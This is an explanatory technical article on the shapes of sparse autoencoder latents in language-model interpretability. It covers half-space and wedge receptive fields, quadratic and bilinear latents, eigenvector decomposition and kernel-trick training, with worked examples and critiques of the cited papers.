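# The shapes of sparse autoencoder latents: directions, clusters and curved surfaces

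## Activations, latents and the assumption that concepts are directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each word the language model processes, the autoencoder takes a long list of numbers from inside the model and rebuilds it from a few of the many parts it has learned. Each part has its own unit, called a latent, whose output gives the amount of that part in the list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It is appealing because many latents seem to correspond to something a person can name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for words that begin with "w".

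A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can plot the points that activate a given latent. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, described three kinds of plot. Most often, the points that strongly activate the latent extend from a large cloud near zero along one or a few straight directions. Some plots show clusters, which are separate groups of points with little or nothing between them. In others, the points follow a curved manifold, a smooth bent line or surface such as a ring. Dooms and Gauderis used quadratic latents, which multiply coordinates together, whereas standard latents only take weighted sums of them. Standard latents rest on the assumption that every concept is a direction, which is why clusters and curves are noteworthy.

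### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that Dooms and Gauderis studied, the list has 1,024 entries. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues remarked in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

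A concept, which much of the literature calls a feature, is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the last, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a concept can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that researchers try to measure in the activation vectors or to alter by changing those vectors.

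The linear representation hypothesis says where concepts sit in the space. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Here x is the activation vector, the d's are fixed directions, and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis as this kind of sparse sum over a dictionary of directions in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Work on sparse autoencoders usually also requires that the strengths are not negative and allows a constant vector in the sum (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). An activation vector can thus lie far along several directions at once, such as those for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak" (an example from *Mechanistic Indicators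 of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The idea draws heavily on word embeddings, the vectors that earlier models assigned to words. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly matched the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Elhage and colleagues added that such regularity is to be expected because a network layer consists mostly of weighted sums. A weighted sum can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction, but a concept in some curved form would take several steps.

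Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it, since any counterexample can be treated as an exception. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. They show that the choice of concept can decide the result, using an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction, told black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when telling "my disc" from "your disc".

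Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a special case. In their account, each concept occupies a manifold, and a concept is a direction when its manifold is a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin.

### Superposition

If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a space of 1,024 dimensions could hold at most 1,024 concepts. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks can hold more by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition.

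Three concepts in a plane are enough to see how it works. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. For concepts that are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement points them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Projecting the activation vector onto a concept's direction gives a reading of that concept's strength. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is d₁ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and setting negative numbers to zero removes them. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both still show, but at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

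Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model, describes an intermediate stage in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some concepts.

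The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space can hold far more of them than a plane, with only slight interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the geometry in their toy models would carry over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

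If activation vectors are sparse sums of overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions and the strengths from the vectors alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two formulas:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dz

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W, which has one row per latent, and adds a bias b, one number per latent. This gives each latent a weighted sum of the entries of x. Then comes the threshold. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a latent with a bias of −2 stays at zero until its weighted sum exceeds 2. The result z is the sparse code, and its entries are the activations of the latents. The decoder multiplies z by the matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions, or atoms. In effect it adds up the atoms of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, and the sum is the reconstruction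 x′. (Most versions also add a constant vector at this point.)

Training adjusts W, b and D to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a large sample of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using latents, equal to the sum of their activations times a constant λ that sets its strength. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could learn to copy its input, which wouldn't help explain it. The columns of D usually have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the code smaller.

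He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes any value above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

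Suppose the three directions from the triangle are both the columns of D and the rows of W, and b is zero. For the activation vector x = (2, 0), which contains the first concept at strength 2, the weighted sums Wx are 2, −1 and −1. The threshold sets the negative sums to zero, leaving the code z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x exactly, and the loss is 2λ.

If the second concept is also present at strength 1, then x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The weighted sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, the code is (1.5, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). Interference has removed the second concept from the code and reduced the first from 2 to 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90, compared with 0.30 for the correct code (2, 1, 0).

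No other choice of W and b would fix this for every mixture, because the true strength of the first concept follows one linear formula between d₁ and d₂ and another between d₁ and d₃, and a latent can use only one. Classical sparse coding avoids the problem by searching for the best code separately for each activation vector, which is slow. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the encoder as a fast substitute for that search and calls the loss in quality the amortization gap, the established term. The gap is severe in a plane with three concepts, but there is much less interference to cause it in a space of a thousand dimensions, where most directions barely overlap.

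The second formula, x′ = Dz, restates the linear representation hypothesis, with the columns of D as the directions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) labels it this way, and labels the use of more latents than dimensions as the superposition hypothesis. The standard method therefore assumes that concepts are directions, so it cannot by itself show that they are. If the data lie on a ring, it will still return a list of directions, and the reconstruction may be quite good.

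### Splitting and absorption

The penalty also affects which latents training produces. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a "math" latent may be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They regard this as fairly harmless because the separate latents are easy to recognise.

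Absorption is a worse problem, and it arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present at strength 1. A code with a separate latent for each concept activates both latents, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the atom for "short" tilts until it points halfway between the two directions, that latent alone gives the same perfect reconstruction with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" latent whose atom includes the S direction, and a "starts with S" latent that fires on other S-words but not on "short".

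Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four concepts in perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with another, absorption appeared, even though every concept was still a sparse direction. They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all. In a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, for example, the main "starts with S" latent did not fire on the token "short", and a latent specific to that word fired instead. A hole in the region where a latent fires may therefore come from the sparsity penalty, with no corresponding gap in the network's own representation.

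### Three things called geometry

The word "geometry" has three meanings in this literature. It can refer to the region of activation space in which a latent responds (its receptive field), the arrangement of the data inside that region, or the arrangement of the dictionary directions relative to one another. The triangles and pentagons described by Elhage and colleagues are geometry in the third sense.

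Their pentagon shows that the dictionary directions, the region where a latent is active and the data in that region can have different shapes. The five dictionary directions are 72 degrees apart in a plane. A latent for one of them, with a bias of zero, is active at every point with a positive projection onto its direction, which is half of the plane. If concepts only ever occur one at a time, the data lie on five rays from the origin, and three of these rays fall inside that half. At the same distance from the origin, the latent's activation on the two neighbouring rays is 0.31 times its activation on its own ray. A plot of the data that activate this latent would therefore show three rays rather than a pentagon.

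Directions, clusters and curved manifolds, in the sense of Dooms and Gauderis, are arrangements of the data within the region that a latent picks out. This section describes the region first and then the arrangements, because the region limits which shapes a latent can reveal.

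## Which activation vectors make a latent respond

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "receptive field" from neuroscience to compare types of sparse autoencoder. For a latent with a built-in threshold, the receptive field is the set of activation vectors that give an output above zero. Quadratic latents have no built-in threshold, so researchers have to choose one. The encoder's formula allows only certain kinds of boundary for the receptive field, and training determines where the boundary lies.

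### Half-spaces

The boundary of a standard latent's receptive field is the set of points x where w·x + b = 0. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface, in more. The receptive field is the half-space on one side of this boundary. The weights w set the direction the boundary faces, and the bias b sets its distance from the origin.

With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, for example, the latent is active at every point whose first coordinate exceeds 1. This half-space includes (1.2, 0.9), (1.2, 500) and (1000, 0), because the first coordinate has no upper limit and the second can take any value. JumpReLU gives different outputs from ReLU just above the threshold, but its receptive field is also a half-space.

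A single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activation vectors from all others, a property called linear separability. This can fail even when the vectors lie on a line. If three concepts are at positions 1, 2 and 3, a latent can be active for the third alone or for the second and third together, but never for the second alone.

Two latents together can isolate a concept that neither isolates alone. If one is active above 1.5 and another above 2.5, the concept at position 2 lies where the first is active and the second is not. Hindupur and colleagues show that the on-off patterns of ReLU latents divide the whole space into convex polytopes, which are flat-faced regions without dents. So the information is often present in the code, but someone who reads latents one at a time will miss it.

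### Wedges and prototypes

A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest weighted sums for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, with K = 1, the latent for d₁ is active where the projection onto d₁ is the largest of the three, which is within 60 degrees of d₁. A ReLU latent with zero bias would be active within 90 degrees. Doubling the length of x doubles all three projections and leaves their order unchanged, so the receptive field is a wedge with its point at the origin.

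In higher dimensions, the receptive field is a union of such wedges, which Hindupur and colleagues call hyperpyramids. TopK thus relies on angular separability, meaning that concepts have to lie in different directions. Two concepts in the same direction but at different distances from the origin always activate the same latents. Typical implementations first subtract a learned vector from x, which moves the tip of the wedges away from the origin. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation vector, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

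Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both restrictions. Each latent has a prototype, a learned point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from x to every prototype. A function called sparsemax then turns the distances into a code whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. Prototypes near x get large entries, and distant ones get exactly zero. The reconstruction is a weighted average of the atoms, so SpaDE represents concepts as points instead of directions, in the terms of Bhalla and colleagues.

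Suppose SpaDE has prototypes at positions 1, 3 and 5 on a line, with its scaling parameter set to 1. The latent for position 3 is then active only between 1.75 and 4.25. No ReLU latent can be active on only a bounded interval like this. In several dimensions, a SpaDE latent's receptive field is a union of convex polytopes near its prototype. The boundaries are flat even though SpaDE uses squared distances, because the squared length of the input appears in every distance and cancels when sparsemax compares them.

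### What each architecture missed

Hindupur and colleagues tested ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE on data with known concepts. For the first test, they generated six round clusters in a plane, one per concept, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. They trained autoencoders with 128 latents and scored each latent against each concept with F1. This score combines the fraction of the points activating the latent that belong to the concept with the fraction of the concept's points that activate the latent, and a perfect score is 1.

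A half-plane can isolate an outer cluster, but not an inner one. If an inner cluster is centred at (1, 0), its centre lies inside the triangle formed by the outer centres at (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0), so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer centre. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on the outer concept they were scored on but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. A half-plane pointing directly at the inner cluster also includes both of its outer neighbours, which gives an F1 of exactly 0.5. Tilting the half-plane by 30 degrees would exclude one neighbour and raise the score to about 0.67, so the trained latents scored somewhat below what a half-plane allows.

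TopK scored about equally, and rather poorly, on both concepts, although its best single latent isolated the outer cluster well. SpaDE scored 1 on both but split one cluster into two groups. All four types had similar reconstruction error. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the team's plain-language account of the work, concludes that the usual comparison of reconstruction error against sparsity is not enough to judge whether an autoencoder finds concepts.

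The second test represented concepts of different dimension with five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a K just large enough for the 6-dimensional cluster was too small for the others. The other three types used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and passed 80% for nearly all clusters and settings.

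Hindupur and colleagues then tested the autoencoders on real networks. They trained two-layer language models on sentences from a simple artificial grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favored the older types, because their settings were the best found in a search, while SpaDE kept its settings from the synthetic data. On activations from the image model DINOv2, with ten image classes as the concepts, SpaDE again had the most selective latents, and some of them matched a class perfectly.

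The synthetic results follow almost directly from the shapes of the receptive fields, which makes them convincing but limits what they add. The team chose data that violated the older encoders' assumptions and designed SpaDE to handle such data. They also acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector usually contains many concepts, and the vectors that contain a given concept need not form a cluster. The experiments therefore establish that the encoder limits what a single latent can isolate, but they don't show how often this limit affects concepts in large language models.

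### Squared projections

A quadratic latent computes z = xᵀWx, the sum of all products of two coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight in the matrix W. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, z depends only on the sum Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ, so we can always treat W as symmetric.

Products can change a latent's receptive field only if they are in the encoder. *PolySAE* (2026) puts products of latent activations in the decoder and keeps a standard linear encoder, which changes how the autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector but not which activation vectors make a latent respond.

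Dooms and colleagues describe three versions of the idea. They call these hypotheses but adopt them as working assumptions, not as claims about networks. All three concern xxᵀ, the table of all products of two coordinates of x. For x = (1.2, 0.9), the table contains 1.44, 0.81 and two entries of 1.08.

- The quadratic representation hypothesis holds that this table is a sparse sum of symmetric matrices from a dictionary, with no restriction on the matrices.
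- The atomic hypothesis restricts each matrix to the form wwᵀ, which corresponds to one direction w.
- The composite hypothesis lies between them: each matrix is a weighted sum of a few such wwᵀ terms, with directions from a list that all the latents share.

An atomic latent computes (w·x)², the square of the projection of x onto w. With w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 1, it is active where x₁ > 1 or x₁ < −1, and inactive in the slab between. Its activation is lowest near the hyperplane w·x = 0 and grows with distance from it. Dooms and colleagues, who give this formula, instead call the receptive field a "symmetric slab" and say that the latent measures how close x is to a hyperplane.

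Every quadratic latent also has the same activation at x and at −x, because the two minus signs cancel in each product. Dooms and colleagues consider this antipodal symmetry useful when a network uses both ends of a direction for one concept, since a standard autoencoder would need two latents. They cite the toy models of Elhage and colleagues as examples, but in those models the two ends of a direction belonged to different concepts, which a squared projection would merge.

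### The exponential gap

Dooms and colleagues also prove a theorem that appears to show that squared projections are far more selective than linear ones. Let w have length 1, and draw x at random from all vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the theorem compares two probabilities:

P((w·x)² > τ) / P(w·x > τ)

According to the theorem, this ratio shrinks in proportion to e^(−dτ(1−τ)/2) as d grows. With τ = 0.5 and d = 1,024, the ratio is about 10⁻⁵⁶. Dooms and colleagues conclude that quadratic atoms are sparse by nature.

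The gap comes from applying the same threshold, 0.5, to a projection and to its square. The projection of a random unit vector in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/32. The linear latent responds when the projection is above 0.5, which is 16 standard deviations. The squared latent responds when the projection is beyond 0.71 in either direction, which is 22.6 standard deviations. A random projection passes 22.6 standard deviations much less often than 16, but a linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be just as strict.

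If we instead set the threshold on the square to 0.25, both latents require a projection of size 0.5. The ratio is then exactly 2, because the squared latent also responds to vectors on the opposite side. So on a fair comparison, squaring makes the latent slightly less selective for random vectors.

A smaller problem is that the stated rate is inaccurate, because the proof approximates the distribution of the projection with a normal curve, which is accurate near the centre but not this far into the tail. The exact distribution gives a ratio that shrinks like (1 + τ)^(−(d−1)/2), or about 10⁻⁹⁰ in the example. This widens the gap, but the gap is still due to the mismatched thresholds.

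Squaring the projections increases the ratios between them. Projections of 0.5 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 5, and their squares differ by a factor of 25. A few strong activations therefore stand out more against the rest, which changes sparsity measures based on relative size. Squaring doesn't change the order of the activation vectors by size of projection.

### Sums and differences of squares

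Combining several projections gives quadratic latents new shapes. Take w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so the projections of x are its coordinates x₁ and x₂. The table compares five latents at two points and gives the region where each exceeds 1.

| Latent | Value at (1.2, 0.9) | Value at (1.5, 0) | Region above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1.2 | 1.5 | Half-plane to the right of x₁ = 1 |
| x₁² | 1.44 | 2.25 | Outside the slab from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1 |
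| x₁² + x₂² | 2.25 | 2.25 | Outside the circle of radius 1 |
| x₁² − x₂² | 0.63 | 2.25 | Two regions, left and right, beyond the branches of a hyperbola |
| x₁x₂ | 1.08 | 0 | Two regions, upper right and lower left, beyond the branches of a hyperbola |

The level set of a latent is the set of points where it has one fixed value. For the sum of squares, every level set above zero is a circle, or an ellipse if the squares have unequal positive weights. For the difference of squares, it is a hyperbola, a curve with two separate branches.

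The sum measures how much of x lies in the plane of w₁ and w₂, however it is divided between them. In the table, (1.5, 0) scores as high as (1.2, 0.9) even though it has no w₂ component. This contradicts Dooms and colleagues' interpretation of the sum as a detector for the conjunction of w₁ and w₂. The product x₁x₂ is closer to a conjunction, since it is zero whenever either component is zero, but it is also high when both components are negative, because of the antipodal symmetry.

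They interpret the difference as "w₁ and not w₂", which fits better. Adding a w₂ component of 0.9 to the point (1.2, 0) lowers the activation from 1.44 to 0.63. But a strong w₂ component does not always reduce the activation to zero, because whether the latent responds depends only on how the two magnitudes compare. At (3, 2.5), for example, the activation is 2.75.

The product also explains a remark by Dooms and Gauderis that single bilinear latents respond strongly in cone-like regions. Their basic latent multiplies two projections, (l·x)(r·x), with separately learned directions l and r. If l and r are the same, it is a squared projection. Otherwise it can be rewritten as a difference of two squares, as in the two-dimensional case:

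x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Adding linear latents before the threshold brings no comparable gain. The sum w₁·x + w₂·x equals (w₁ + w₂)·x, which is a single linear latent with a new direction, so its receptive field is another half-space. For example, if the two latents are x₁ and x₂, their sum at (1.2, 0.9) is 2.1, and the region where it exceeds 1 lies beyond the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. This is why Dooms and colleagues claim that linear latents compose poorly. The claim does not extend to sums of activations after the threshold, because the region where ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) exceeds 1 has a boundary with two corners.

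### Eigenvectors as axes

The formula for a composite latent may contain many squared projections onto directions that are not perpendicular, which makes the shape hard to see. A standard result in linear algebra, the spectral theorem, turns any symmetric W into a simpler sum:

xᵀWx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The v's are eigenvectors, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the λ's are their eigenvalues, which can be positive, negative or zero. No term multiplies projections onto different eigenvectors, so each eigenvector contributes to the activation separately. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to network layers that multiply projections, and found that a few eigenvectors often gave an interpretable account of image classifiers and language models.

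The eigenvectors are the axes of the level sets. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the ellipse at level τ extends √(τ/λ) from the centre along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so it is narrowest along the one with the largest eigenvalue. When the signs are mixed, the latent's activation rises along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and falls along those with negative ones.

Suppose a latent adds the squared projections onto (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), two directions about 53 degrees apart. Its eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first lies halfway between the original directions and the second is perpendicular to the first, so neither matches an original direction. The ellipse where the latent equals 1 extends 0.79 along the first eigenvector and 1.58 along the second. If the original directions stood for two concepts in superposition, someone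 who interpreted each eigenvector as a concept would find a blend of the two concepts and a contrast between them.

A latent with only a few non-zero eigenvalues depends on only a few directions in the space. If a latent in 1,024 dimensions has two positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, its boundary is an ellipse in the plane of the two corresponding eigenvectors and extends without limit along the other 1,022 directions, forming a cylinder. This is why a low-dimensional plot can be informative. Pearce and colleagues note that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude give the best approximation to W for a given number of terms.

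### High values lie outside the ellipse

A composite latent that is a weighted sum of squares with positive weights is zero at the origin and keeps rising outwards, so it exceeds a given threshold everywhere outside an ellipsoid. For example, x₁² + x₂² is 2.25 on the circle of radius 1.5 and 225 on the circle of radius 15. With negative weights, the latent is highest at the origin. Dooms and colleagues describe a composite latent as a measure of how close x is to a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid. Their wording suggests a latent that is most active on the surface, which neither of these is. Detecting the surface itself would need a further step, such as measuring the difference between the latent's value z and a chosen value.

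The length of the activation vectors affects what a high latent value indicates. Dooms and Gauderis divided each activation vector by its length before encoding it, so every input had length 1. For such inputs, the latent x₁² + x₂² has a maximum of 1, which it reaches only when the vector lies entirely in the plane of the first two coordinates. A high value therefore indicates closeness to the plane rather than to a curve within it.

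### No latent has an off-centre level set

The level sets of xᵀWx are also antipodally symmetric. If x is on one, so is −x, so each is centred at the origin. They can be ellipsoids, hyperboloids or cones. They cannot be paraboloids, although both papers on bilinear autoencoders include these among the possible shapes, because a paraboloid lacks this symmetry. For example, the parabola x₂ = x₁², which traces a paraboloid when rotated about its axis, contains (1, 1) but not (−1, −1). Its equation has a linear term, x₂, while xᵀWx has only products of two coordinates.

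Shapes whose equations need a linear term can still appear in a slice of the space. The equation x₁² − x₂x₃ = 0, which contains only products, describes a cone. If every activation vector had x₃ = 1, the equation would reduce to x₁² − x₂ = 0, which describes a parabola. A component that is nearly constant across all activation vectors could therefore act as the missing linear term, and could produce off-centre ellipses in the same way.

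Dooms and Gauderis leave bias terms, which would add linear terms directly, to future work. Dooms and colleagues include a learned offset for each latent in their sparsity penalty, but subtracting a constant from z only selects a different level set with the same centre. The "off-centre" triangle and circle that Dooms and Gauderis report are consistent with this because they are arrangements of the data, not level sets.

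### The boundary and the data can have different shapes

A quadratic latent can have a circular boundary even when the activation vectors don't form a circle. For example, the latent x₁² + x₂² has the value 2.25 everywhere on the circle of radius 1.5 around the origin. It would respond in the same way to activation vectors spread evenly around that circle, to three tight clusters on it, and to a single cluster at (1.5, 0).

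Dooms and colleagues also claim that a composite latent with two eigenvectors is enough to capture a circle and one with three is enough for a sphere. Such a latent can pick out the plane or three-dimensional space in which the shape lies. But if the circle is centred on the origin and the two eigenvalues are equal, the latent's activation is the same at every point on the circle. To recover the position, we need the separate projections onto the two eigenvectors, v₁·x and v₂·x, which the latent squares and adds. To find out whether the data form a circle, clusters or something else, we have to plot those projections for many activation vectors.

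## How quadratic latents are trained and their activations drawn

Training determines which directions a quadratic latent combines, and therefore which projections can be plotted. A standard sparse autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing the activation vector x. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis, and of Dooms and colleagues, instead reconstruct xxᵀ, the table of all products of two coordinates of x. The plots, made after training, show selected tokens along three directions, and the choice of tokens and directions affects the shapes that appear.

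### Rebuilding a table of products

Write X for the table xxᵀ. The autoencoder consists of two formulas:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

X′ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₖWₖ

The first gives the activation of each latent, and the second adds up the latents' matrices, each scaled by its latent's activation, to form the reconstruction X′. The same matrices therefore serve as both encoder and decoder. Both papers report that giving the decoder its own matrices makes almost no difference. There is no threshold, so nearly every latent has a non-zero activation on every token, and activations can be negative.

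The reconstruction error is ‖X′ − X‖², the sum of the squared differences over all entries of the table. Dooms and Gauderis scale every activation vector to length 1 first, while Dooms and colleagues divide the error by ‖X‖². Either step stops the longest vectors from dominating the training.

For example, the input x = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its table has 0.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal and 0.48 in the other two places. If the autoencoder has only two latents, the squares of the two coordinates, then z = (0.36, 0.64). The reconstruction gets the diagonal right but has zeros elsewhere, so the error is 2 × 0.48² ≈ 0.46. Two more latents would bring the error to zero. One multiplies the first coordinate by the second and fills the upper-right entry, and the other multiplies them in the reverse order and fills the lower-left.

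Four latents are enough in a plane because the table has four entries. With 1,024 dimensions, the table has 1,048,576 entries, of which 524,800 are distinct. The autoencoders in the two papers have at most 16,384 latents in their standard set-ups, so, unlike an ordinary autoencoder, they cannot copy their input when there is no sparsity penalty.

The rebuilt table X′ is usually not the product table of any single vector, so the autoencoder does not return an activation vector that could replace x inside the language model. Its errors are also on a different scale from those of an ordinary autoencoder. If an ordinary autoencoder returns a vector of length 1 with a squared error of s, the corresponding error in the table is 2s − s²/2, so an error of 0.10 becomes 0.195. Comparisons between the two kinds of autoencoder have to correct for this.

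### The kernel trick

Computing X′ directly would be slow. Adding up 16,384 matrices of 1,048,576 entries each takes about 17 billion multiplications for a single token. Expanding the square avoids this:

‖X′ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖X‖²

Here K is a table with one row and one column per latent. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the overlap between Wᵢ and Wⱼ, found by multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results. The encoder and decoder share their matrices, so the activation zᵢ is the overlap between Wᵢ and X. The overlap between the whole reconstruction and X, which appears in the middle term, is therefore the sum of the squared activations. The last term is the fourth power of the length of x, which is 1 for scaled vectors. In the example above, the two matrices have no overlap, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives 0.54 − 1.08 + 1 = 0.46, as before.

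K can also be computed without building any W. For two basic latents, each a product (l·x)(r·x), the overlap is

Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ)

and this needs only two sums over 1,024 numbers. The name "kernel trick" comes from an older technique for finding overlaps in a very large space from calculations in a small one. Its simplest case here is the identity that (x·y)² equals the overlap between xxᵀ and yyᵀ.

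Once K is known, computing zᵀKz for 16,384 latents takes about 268 million multiplications per token, 64 times fewer than the direct method. The number of multiplications still grows with the square of the number of latents. K also has about 268 million entries, but the calculation can go through it in blocks, so the whole of K never has to be in memory at once. On a single consumer graphics card, Dooms and Gauderis trained their basic version in about 10 minutes, and Dooms and colleagues trained theirs in about 15.

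### The mixing matrix

A base latent is a single product of two projections, (l·x)(r·x). This product is a difference of two squares, so it has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. Capturing a structure that spans more directions requires combining base latents, so both papers add a mixing matrix that forms weighted sums of them. The matrix has much more freedom in one paper than in the other.

The 2025 matrix, D, compresses 16,384 base latents into 2,048 mixtures, and the decoder has to rebuild the table from the mixtures alone. Dooms and Gauderis compare this bottleneck with the toy models of superposition in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short summary of the work. Base latents can share a mixture if they tend to occur together or if they tend to exclude each other. Overlap in D is therefore evidence that two base latents are statistically related, but not necessarily that they belong to one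 concept.

D is dense, so all its entries can be non-zero. Each mixture may draw on every base latent and depend on all 1,024 dimensions, so a single row of D does not identify a small group of base latents.

In 2026, Dooms and colleagues limited how many entries of the mixing matrix could be non-zero. Their matrix, C, has 8,192 rows, one for each final latent, and 16,384 columns. In the composite version, only 0.1% of its 134 million entries can be non-zero, so each composite latent uses about 16 base latents on average. The limit applies to the whole matrix, so training can give one latent many base latents and another only a few. Training starts with more non-zero entries, reduces them to 0.1% over the first half, and fixes their positions for the last fifth.

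Their definition of a composite latent uses squared projections, each of which adds at most one non-zero eigenvalue. The code trains l and r separately, so a base latent can add two, and a composite latent of 16 base latents can have up to 32, still far below 1,024. For comparison, they trained an atomic version with no mixing and a quadratic version with no limit on C. The kernel trick works for all three because mixing only multiplies the base latents' K by C on one side and by its transpose on the other.

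### Models and training data

| | 2025, with mixing | 2026, composite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Layer used for the plots | 18 | 18 |
| Entries in an activation vector | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Base latents | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Latents after mixing | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Non-zero entries in the mixing matrix | No limit | 0.1% |
| Sequences × tokens × steps | 64 × 256 × 1,024 | 32 × 256 × 2,048 |
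| Training tokens, as listed | About 8 million | About 8 million |
| Training tokens, multiplied out | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |

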